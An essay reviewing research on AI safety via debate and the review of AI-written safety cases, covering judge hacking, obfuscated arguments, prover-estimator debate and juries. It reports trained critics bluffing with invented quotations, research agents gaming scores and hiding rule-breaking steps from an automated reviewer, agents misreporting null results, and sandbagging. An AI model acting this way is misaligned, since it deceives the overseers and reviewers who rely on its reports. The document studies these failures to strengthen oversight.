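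Some of this stability may come from slower learning. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and they used only half of each batch to improve the solutions. Slower learning would delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. It is less clear how slower learning would raise the peak, though the difference in peaks is small.

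Other remedies did worse than the baseline. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit it faster. Asking for solutions in numbered steps led to a lower peak and a quick decline. Critics not trained alongside the solver were no better than no critic.

### How critics exploit the judge

In all the debate results above, the researchers limited the critic to at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem, presumably including many that the solver had got right. The judge favoured length, much as people in the political conversations were swayed by the number of claims a model made. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players. However, 150 words may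 be too few to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limit, training changed how honestly the critic behaved. The default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which won it an occasional vote but seldom a majority. Critics that received openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

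These objections did no harm because the judge could check them. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution, accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its accusations in capitals, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply helped considerably, making accuracy with the weakened judge nearly the same as with the normal judge and no reply. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add nothing, because their untrained critics seldom invented objections, so there was little for a reply to correct.

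Kenton's team also checked whether the critic was unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Using the correct answers for training, they found that the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. So an honest opponent who knows where the flaw is can still fail to get the judge to see it.

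Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less encouraging results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse as training continued.

Kenton's team attribute the difference mainly to the starting point. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions, so the experimenters had to handicap the model by cutting its reasoning short. In Kenton's experiment, both roles still had a lot to learn. This explanation is plausible because a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution gains little from honesty if most solutions are right. The critic also bluffed in Kenton's own runs with a weak judge, which suggests that the two results are compatible.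 Neither design rewarded the critic for being truthful, and in both the outcome depended on how much real error there was to find and how well the judge could check an accusation.

A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If a critic condemns all of them, they all lose about the same amount of reward, and a better solution can still score above a worse one. This does not help a safety review, which exists to produce a verdict, because a reviewer who rejects sound and flawed arguments alike gives the developer no information about which are sound.

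It is also uncertain how far the maths results apply to safety arguments. The judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct, and could sometimes do so by solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to recognise in subjects without such an answer.

### Juries

Judge hacking is easiest when a judge makes the same kind of mistake every time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a dishonest debater can win if the judge's errors are systematic, and that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, as Carro and colleagues report. A debater would then need an argument that exploits the biases of several jurors at once.

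Voting also helps in a simpler way. If each of three jurors is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

People who had read a debate had a pooled accuracy of 59%. If jurors are each right that often and judge independently, a majority vote is right 63% of the time with three jurors and 69% with seven. Voting lowers accuracy when jurors are wrong more often than right. If each is right 44% of the time, a jury of three is right only 41% of the time.

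Carro and colleagues tested voting by reanalysing their data. They sorted 216 people who had each judged a debate alone into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, close to what the formula predicts. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, which still left about 35% of the final verdicts wrong. The gain in the final result was only two more correct groups out of 72, so the advantage of weighting over a plain majority may be luck.

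Many of the juries reached the wrong answer because their members shared a bias. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with a true belief about the general topic, but 44% of the time when most had started with a false one. If the jurors were staff at a single company who all hoped to launch a product, most of them could easily start with a false belief.

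Group discussion did not make human participants more accurate. In another condition, participants read a debate, answered, and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards, while their confidence rose. A review panel would lose little by having its members record their verdicts before they talk, and it would learn how far they agree independently.

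Discussion among model jurors was sometimes harmful. The researchers gave jurors opposing general beliefs and let them deliberate after the debate. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone juror with the right answer gave in to the majority 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a lone juror with the wrong answer, even though the jurors who were right had been more confident. Requiring consensus lowered overall accuracy from 49% to 44%. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that debate among model judges amplified their biases. They studied four biases, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the majority.

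Juries of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% when they deliberated, while juries made of one model fell from 51% to 48%. In the diverse juries, lone dissenters changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. But the diverse jurors also had different invented personalities, so either the personalities or the mix of models could explain the result. Increasing jury size from three to seven made no reliable difference. The researchers did not test independent voting by a diverse jury of models, which probably has the best chance of working.

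None of these juries faced an author trying to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.5 defended statements the researchers had chosen in advance, and it had no information about who would vote. Training a model against a jury would favor arguments that most of the jurors wrongly accept. There may be many such arguments, since the judges in Yue and Vance's experiment and in Zhou's often made the same mistakes.

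## Flaws that neither the reviewer nor the opponent can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a debater with the wrong answer could often hide the false step from an honest opponent. The opponent knew that the answer was wrong, and therefore that the argument for it contained an error, but couldn't say where. Barnes and Christiano called arguments like this obfuscated arguments.

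To build such an argument, the dishonest debater splits the false conclusion into subclaims that together imply it, then keeps splitting those subclaims. The resulting tree must contain an error. In the examples from the physics debates, nobody could tell at the early splits which half contained the error, and the only sure way to find it was to check every subclaim.

Someone can know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it. A simpler example comes from arithmetic. Take a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A debater who claims that the number is prime can say that it has no factors below some value and none above it, and can keep dividing the range in the same way. One of the two subclaims must be false, but to say which, the opponent would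 have to factor the number, and widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that efficiently. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They worried more about the physics arguments because those looked much like honest ones.

This evidence comes from a small team that had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts who might have spotted the errors. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes called it plausible that her recipe does not work for every false claim.

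### A hundred steps, one of them false

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each looks 99% likely to be true. One step is false. An opponent who knows this, but not which step it is, can only pick one at random and will find the flaw 1% of the time. If the opponent must find the flaw to win, the author wins 99 debates out of 100.

A judge could ignore the opponent and do the arithmetic. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

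$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so a reader who is 99% sure of every step should still think the conclusion is probably unsupported. Spot checks improve this slowly. After checking 50 steps and finding them all true, the reader should be about 60% confident in the whole argument, and it takes 90 checks to reach 90%.

The chance that all the steps hold depends heavily on whether they are independent. If a reader knows only that each step is 99% likely, that chance could be anything from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if the steps are either all true or all false, perhaps because they rely on the same set of test results. It is 0% if exactly one step is certain to be false, though it could be any of them, which is how the argument looks to the opponent.

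The judge cannot reject every argument that scores 37%, because a sound argument with 100 necessary steps gets the same score. A dishonest critic can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who accepts this general suspicion will reject long sound arguments, but requiring critics to name the flaw lets obfuscated arguments through.

### How able the author has to be

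Building such an argument takes less ability than refuting it. In the arithmetic example, the author only has to divide a range of numbers, while the opponent has to solve a problem that nobody can solve efficiently. The physics debaters were ordinary skilled people. So an author doesn't need superhuman ability in the subject, but it does need to be able to keep splitting claims for a long time, which models can do.

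The best defense against a hidden flaw depends on what the author knows. If the author knows exactly where the error is, a similar model that can read the author's reasoning should be able to find it too. Irving gave roughly this answer to a commenter, and added that it fails if the author is a much stronger or very different model. An outside reviewer who sees only the finished document is in a worse position than an opponent who can read the author's reasoning.

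An author that deliberately obfuscates may not know where the error is either. Reading its reasoning would then reveal at most that it doubts the conclusion.

The flaw can also arise by accident. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and the programmer is unlikely to know where they are. Similarly, a model that sincerely believes a system is safe could write a long safety argument with flaws it can't locate, and a critic that is a copy of that model would probably believe the conclusion too. Accidental flaws are probably more common in safety review than deliberate ones, and perhaps nobody will suspect that anything is wrong.

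As the quick test for primes suggests, reviewers can defend against such flaws by testing the conclusion directly. If a reviewer gets the system to do something that is impossible according to the safety case, they have refuted the argument without knowing which step is false.

### Prover-estimator debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to drop this assumption by asking the opponent only to say how uncertain it is about each part of the argument, which is easier than finding the flaw. They call the argument's author Alice (the prover) and the opponent Bob (the estimator).

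1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge directly.

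In each round, Alice names the direction of Bob's error. She is paid the size of the error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong. Bob's payment is the opposite of hers. In the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's probability and the human's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between the probability he gave a claim and the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. Alice also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger the more Bob agrees with her answer.

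In the example with 100 steps, Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, because he believes that exactly one step is false and doesn't know which. If Alice doesn't know either, the best she can do is pick a step at random and say, for instance, that Bob's estimate is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so her expected payment is

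$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Saying "too high" also earns Alice zero on average, so the obfuscation has gained her nothing, and Bob never had to find the flaw. If Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, she could pick that step, say "too high" and earn 0.99. The theory excludes this case by letting Bob use everything Alice can work out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that takes only moderately more computation and keeps her from gaining much from wrong answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with some individual errors. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he has to consider at once, so Alice can present only a few at a time. The procedure that the proof uses to construct Bob's strategy can't be run because it needs the true answers, so in practice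 training would have to find a good Bob in some other way.

### What the stability condition demands

The protocol also has to reward Alice when she is right, which requires a restriction on her arguments. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.01 on each step, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging one. The rewards therefore barely differ between this case and the earlier one.

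Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that small errors in the subclaims cannot have large effects on the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has $\rho = 100$, since a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Repeatedly splitting the argument in two doesn't help, because each split has $\rho = 2$ and it takes seven levels of splitting to reach single steps, so the factors multiply to $2^7 = 128$.

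Arguments from many pieces of evidence do much better. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, and $\rho$ is only 4.

The protocol needs Alice's argument to be stable only so that she can win when she is right. If she offers an unstable argument for a false conclusion, Bob can still beat her. When arguments are unstable, the protocol therefore fails in the safer direction, by rejecting some correct ones. How serious this is depends on how many true claims have a stable argument. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but they ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can tell that they are independent.

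Safety cases tend to mix the two structures. Part of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is very stable, because if the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, the conclusion survives an error in one set of tests. But both sets of tests rely on the premise that severe harm requires such abilities, which the CrowdStrike example challenged, and the whole argument fails if that premise is wrong.

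Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about how serious obfuscated arguments are. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a reviewer could always be safe by rejecting both. She also noted that the stability condition rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct. This criticism seems right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only to mitigate the problem.

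### What researchers found in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the current version of prover-estimator debate. Bob can reject an argument outright if it is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise, he picks one of Alice's subclaims at random, using weights he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice's conclusion is false, each pick has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of landing on a false subclaim. The guarantee now applies to every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

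The table shows how the number of checks depends on the argument's structure when the conclusion is false by the smallest possible margin.

| Argument | $\rho$ | Chance that one random check finds an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps must hold | 100 | 1% | 95 |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and Alice says 50 do | 50 | 2% | 48 |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and Alice says 66 do | About 4 | 26% | 10 |

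*The last two rows adapt an example from Li and colleagues. The number of checks assumes that nobody checks the same item twice.*

In this protocol Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's subclaims, not which of them are false. This is encouraging for outside reviewers who know less than the developer. A reviewer could ask a safety case's author how many of the case's claims would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, and send the case back if the answer is one and nobody can check that claim thoroughly.

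Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. The number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of separate judgments that have to be right for the argument to hold. The proof assumes that a checker can learn about a step only by asking for a human judgment on it. Progress on long, delicate arguments would therefore have to come from another source of information, such as the debaters' own sense of where a mistake is likely to be. Barnes had hoped for something similar. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible, and a protocol that could recognise when debaters have this kind of insight might safely accept more arguments.

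The condition still applies without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers guarantees with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, these guarantees require either an argument that still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong or a kind of algebraic structure that human judgments are unlikely to have. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can verify. This should help when such a point exists and the models can find it, but they can't find one in an obfuscated argument.

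The one attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and in the debate they print, its guesses stayed close to 50%. The prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the theory, but they see a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. Their experiment is too small to establish such a mismatch. The debates were shallow, the models struggled to follow the rules, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation.

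They are right that a good strategy can exist without training ever finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field as a whole and argues that the theory should centre on learning.

### Training models to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the author to write arguments whose errors are easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept. These had to be correct when the model played a "helpful" prover and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. They repeated this over several rounds, so each new verifier had to judge more convincing incorrect solutions.

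Training made the verifier harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This happened even though the training had used only a small model as the checker. The same training produced both clearer correct arguments and more convincing wrong ones, and the role the model is playing determines which a reviewer gets.

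A developer would deploy the helpful version, which has learned to be clear when it is right, but that may not make its unintended mistakes easier to spot. The method also needs problems with known answers, because training the provers and the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct. Clear writing learned in subjects like mathematics would therefore have to carry over to safety arguments. Even if every step is clear, a reviewer who has time to check only ten of the 100 steps can still miss the flaw.

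Later work has added critics to this kind of training. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. This discourages the first critic from inventing objections, which was the problem in Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weak judge.

### Errors that every judge shares

All of these protocols end with a human judging a simple claim. A false step can be easy to find and still pass review if everyone who could judge it makes the same mistake.

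Suppose a safety argument includes the step "the system completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, so it fails less than once in 1,000 runs". The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Many readers would accept the step anyway, and an opponent who points to it still loses if the judge finds the step convincing. A judge trained in statistics would solve the problem here. An error that nobody knows people make is harder to deal with, and a larger jury would share it.

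*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined the reasons human judges gave for their verdicts after debates designed to trigger known biases. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no type of reasoning protected judges from the bias. The groups were small, so a protective effect could have gone unnoticed. Buhl and colleagues say their debate-based safety case needs, among other things, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

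Irving proposed a partial remedy in 2025. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The protocol lets Bob overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overrules, so she cannot rely on any small set of human judgments. This result is for debaters with unlimited computing power.

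The main difficulty, which Irving himself raised, is deciding which questions $\epsilon$ is a share of. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer every debate into that 1%. Measuring $\epsilon$ on the questions that come up in debates avoids this mismatch, but $\epsilon$ could then be much higher than 1%.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ for questions with no known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger expert teams with more time. That would find errors due to haste or ignorance, but not errors the experts share. The other suggestion was to raise $\epsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly, which sets the safety margin by what is convenient.

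The same commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any one debate may be a tiny share of all questions. If Bob chooses what to overrule after seeing the topic, he could overrule all of them. This is a serious problem for safety cases, because questions about one AI system surely make up much less than 1% of the questions people answer. Bob could therefore reject even an excellent safety case for that system.

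Prover-estimator debate can also fail when human judges are systematically biased. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice, the prover, writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the human verdicts inconsistent. Bob, the estimator, would then lose money either for disagreeing with the humans or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, because debate is only a shortcut to the verdict that humans would reach if they judged every part of the argument, and that verdict may be wrong. His example was automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety methods.

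### What formal proof removes and what it leaves

Mathematical proofs are the extreme case of an unstable argument, because one bad step ruins them. They are also the only kind of argument in which a machine can check every step. Lean is a program that accepts a proof, written in its own formal language, only if each step follows from the ones before it. The proof's length and the quality of its writing don't affect the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for subclaims that depend on messier evidence.

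Even when Lean has checked a proof, the reviewer still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim in the safety case. Suppose a developer proves that a filter blocks every message containing a certain password, and the safety case concludes that the model cannot leak the password. The model could still leak it by sending it backwards or in two halves, so the safety claim would be false even though every step of the proof is correct. The proof also relies on assumptions about the world that Lean cannot check, for example that every message goes through the filter.

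The theory of debate shows both the benefit and the limit of formal proof. An early preprint on prover-estimator debate contained an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. A full Lean proof would presumably have exposed it sooner, since Lean would not have accepted the faulty theorem. But Lean could not have checked whether the corrected definition describes the arguments that people and models make. Likewise, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which presents an earlier protocol, formalises one of its theorems in Lean, but this does not show that human judges behave as the theorem assumes.

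Models can't yet reliably notice this kind of mismatch. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined shortcuts in models' solutions to hard science problems. A solution that takes a shortcut avoids the analysis the problem was meant to test, for instance by homing in on the answer numerically, even though every step may be correct. When three models looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions, two flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%. A tool that searched for faulty steps was no substitute, since fewer than half of the solutions it flagged took a shortcut.

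Formal proof at least reduces how much people have to read. A reviewer can spend weeks on a page of definitions and assumptions, but not on every page of a 500-page argument. But the author usually chooses what to prove, and a model that has learned to please its raters could easily prove a convenient statement and describe it as if it were the one the reviewer asked for.

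## How a flawed argument gets through safety case review

When a model proves a convenient statement, it makes only one of the many choices that go into a safety case. Someone also selects the evidence, explains the results, argues from them to the claim, and answers reviewers' doubts after the first review. A language model can now do all of this, and often the underlying research as well.

Selection of evidence is the hardest part of an argument for a reviewer to see, because the omitted evidence is not in the document. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score from noise in the scoring. Others hid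 a rule-breaking step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The true rate could be higher because the monitoring may have missed some cheating.

In a different experiment, agents misinterpreted their results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents tested their hypotheses on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantive result. The same mistake would be serious in an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the evidence for that claim consists of negative results.

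The agents also handled criticism badly, adding caveats when AI reviewers found problems but continuing in the same direction. In a safety case, reviewers can easily mistake a caveat for an answer. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the tests were hard enough, and the next version might add a thoughtful paragraph about the limits of testing but leave the claim unchanged.

Sometimes a safety case omits the argument linking its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Readers supply the connection themselves, probably without noticing.

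Reviewers may not examine the argument itself. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whom Yu and colleagues cite, compares their work to archaeology because they have to dig the argument out of a very long document. He warns that this effort can lead them to do superficial reviews that focus on presentation. A model can produce excellent presentation very easily, so such a review offers very little protection.

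### How much of each argument is prose

The four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues identified differ in how much a reviewer can check against results.

| Kind of argument | Central claim | What a reviewer can check | What is left to prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe | Test scores and logs | A model with the ability would have passed the tests |
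| Control | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried | Results of exercises in which testers try to defeat the safeguards | The testers tried as hard and as cleverly as the model could |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't | Its behaviour in tests, and some measurements of its internal activity | It will behave the same way when the stakes are real |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers' record on questions with known answers | That record carries over to this question |

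*The four kinds come from Clymer and colleagues. The division into checkable results and prose does not.*

Inability arguments depend least on written reasoning, but they stop working as models become more capable, and developers then have to rely on the other three kinds of argument. Deference arguments are the most exposed to persuasion, because their evidence is a model's judgement and the model also writes any reasons the reviewer asks for.

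The debate-based safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) is a trustworthiness argument for an AI research agent working inside its developer. Its four main claims are that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest during deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate some errors. A reviewer can check the first claim against debate results. The second assumes, among other things, that the people who judged the training debates gave good verdicts. If those judges often accepted convincing errors, excellent debate results would be evidence of persuasive ability instead of honesty.

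The fourth claim helps, because a few mistakes would not be fatal, but it does not cover a bias that all the judges share.

### Two hundred failed tests

Suppose a developer claims that a new model cannot copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. The evidence is 200 test tasks covering parts of that job, all of which the model failed. The developer asks another model to write up the tests, and the draft includes this invented passage:

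> The model had every reasonable opportunity to succeed. We developed 200 tasks with outside specialists and ran them in a standard agent environment, in line with earlier evaluations. The model completed none of them. Transcripts show it losing track of its plan on longer tasks, which points to a basic limit on its ability to plan ahead.

A hurried reviewer sees many tasks, specialist involvement and a plausible reason for the failures. A reviewer who knows some statistics might also calculate that zero successes in 200 independent attempts puts the true success rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The calculation is right, but only for the set-up the developer used.

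| Wording in the passage | Record in the test logs |
|---|---|
| "every reasonable opportunity" | One attempt per task, with a general-purpose prompt and no practice on similar tasks |
| "a standard agent environment" | A limit of 30 steps, and a tool that cut off long outputs |
| "a basic limit on its ability to plan ahead" | 124 runs hit the step limit, 46 ended in tool errors, and 30 ended in a wrong answer |

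The weakness is in the elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do. Only 30 of the 200 runs ended with the model getting something wrong. The passage contains no invented facts, and the model that wrote it may have seen only a summary of the results.

A reviewer can expose the problem by asking how someone who can certainly do these tasks would have scored in the same set-up. If a skilled engineer, held to 30 steps and the same faulty tool, would also have failed most of them, the model's failures are weak evidence about its ability. Laboratory scientists call this comparison a positive control. The reviewer can ask the question without suspecting the tool or the step limit. Only another test can answer it, so an assurance that the environment is well established in the field is not enough.

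A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 30% chance that the model has the ability. With it, the model would solve 5% of the tasks in a good set-up and 0.1% in a weak one. Without it, the model would solve none. If $L$ is the chance that a model with the ability fails every task, then after seeing only failures the reviewer should believe that the model has the ability with probability

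$$\frac{0.3\,L}{0.3\,L+0.7}$$

| What the reviewer knows about the set-up | After 200 failures | After 400 failures |
|---|---|---|
| It is good | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| It is weak | 26% | 22% |
| It is equally likely to be either | 15% | 13% |

*All figures are invented, and the tasks are treated as independent.*

Adding two hundred tasks to an evaluation barely helps a reviewer who doesn't know how good the set-up was. One positive control could show whether the set-up was good, but reviewers notice the number of tasks more readily.

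### What older industries learned

Reviewers approved badly flawed safety cases long before models could write them. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was the best opportunity to catch the design flaws involved. BAE Systems, which did most of the work on it, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without telling its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years.

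Review of the Nimrod safety case failed even though anyone who opened the reports and counted the open hazards could see the gaps. If a capable language model had written the reports, it might have explained in a paragraph why each hazard was acceptable, and even a careful reader could have missed the gaps. Nimrod is therefore evidence that review can fail even when the author is unpersuasive, but it doesn't show how much worse a persuasive author would make things.

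Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format is partly to blame, because asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about assuming the conclusion, but he wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and proposed calling them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

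Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found enough bad reasoning in published safety arguments to draw up *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covers six safety arguments, including some that the researchers wrote themselves for small drones, and sorts the doubts about them, called defeaters, into seven broad categories. In papers from 2004 to 2024, the researchers frequently found partial assurance cases that mentioned no defeaters. These studies show that flawed arguments get published, but they can't show how common such arguments are among approved safety cases, because companies keep most of those private.

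Defenders reply that the failures come from doing safety cases badly. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case grows out of risk management that starts before the system exists and continues until it is retired. For example, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. In their view, AI developers have adopted the document without the process, since most proposed AI safety cases come at the end of development and rely on the finished model having done nothing bad in testing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answered that gathering evidence about risk is the purpose of a safety case.

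This defence is a little too convenient, because it lets defenders blame every failure on bad practice. But it suggests a protection against persuasive authors. If engineers keep dated records of hazards and decisions as they work, a reviewer can compare the final text with records made before anyone knew what it would need to argue. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale by requiring each of their agents to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. Nobody could change the paper afterwards, and an automated reviewer rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description.

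### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice when they reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias. They used Assurance 2.0, which aims for confidence that no credible remaining doubt could overturn.

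Each of the six reviewers first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. Two then took one branch of the argument each, checked the logic of every element, listed the defeaters they found, and criticised each other's work. The team also listed ways the model could cause severe harm and compared the list with DeepMind's. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment. In one, they argued that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

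The safety case relies on the premise that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm. It labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither. They found only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees had worked in the past, which they considered an intuitive analogy. Anyone who trusted the label would have skipped one of the weakest premises in the document, even if no one intended the label to mislead.

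They also found that the safety case never defines "severe harm" and that "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A vague claim is easier to defend because the author can choose the narrower reading whenever a reviewer objects.

Some of the team's criticisms are weaker than others. Besides the CrowdStrike failure, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The team had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties, so this loss doesn't qualify. They also count the argument's either-or structure as a breach of the notation's rules, although that structure lets the conclusion survive an error in one set of tests. Reviewers who set out to find faults will find some in any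 document. The team tried their method on only one safety case, and nobody knows whether that case is sound, so we can't tell whether the method would let a sound case through.

Barrett and colleagues spent some of their three months reconstructing things the paper lacked, such as a description of the whole system and its safeguards. They had little contact with DeepMind. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material, which would have taken much less work. Formally weighing the evidence made them look at it from several angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful".

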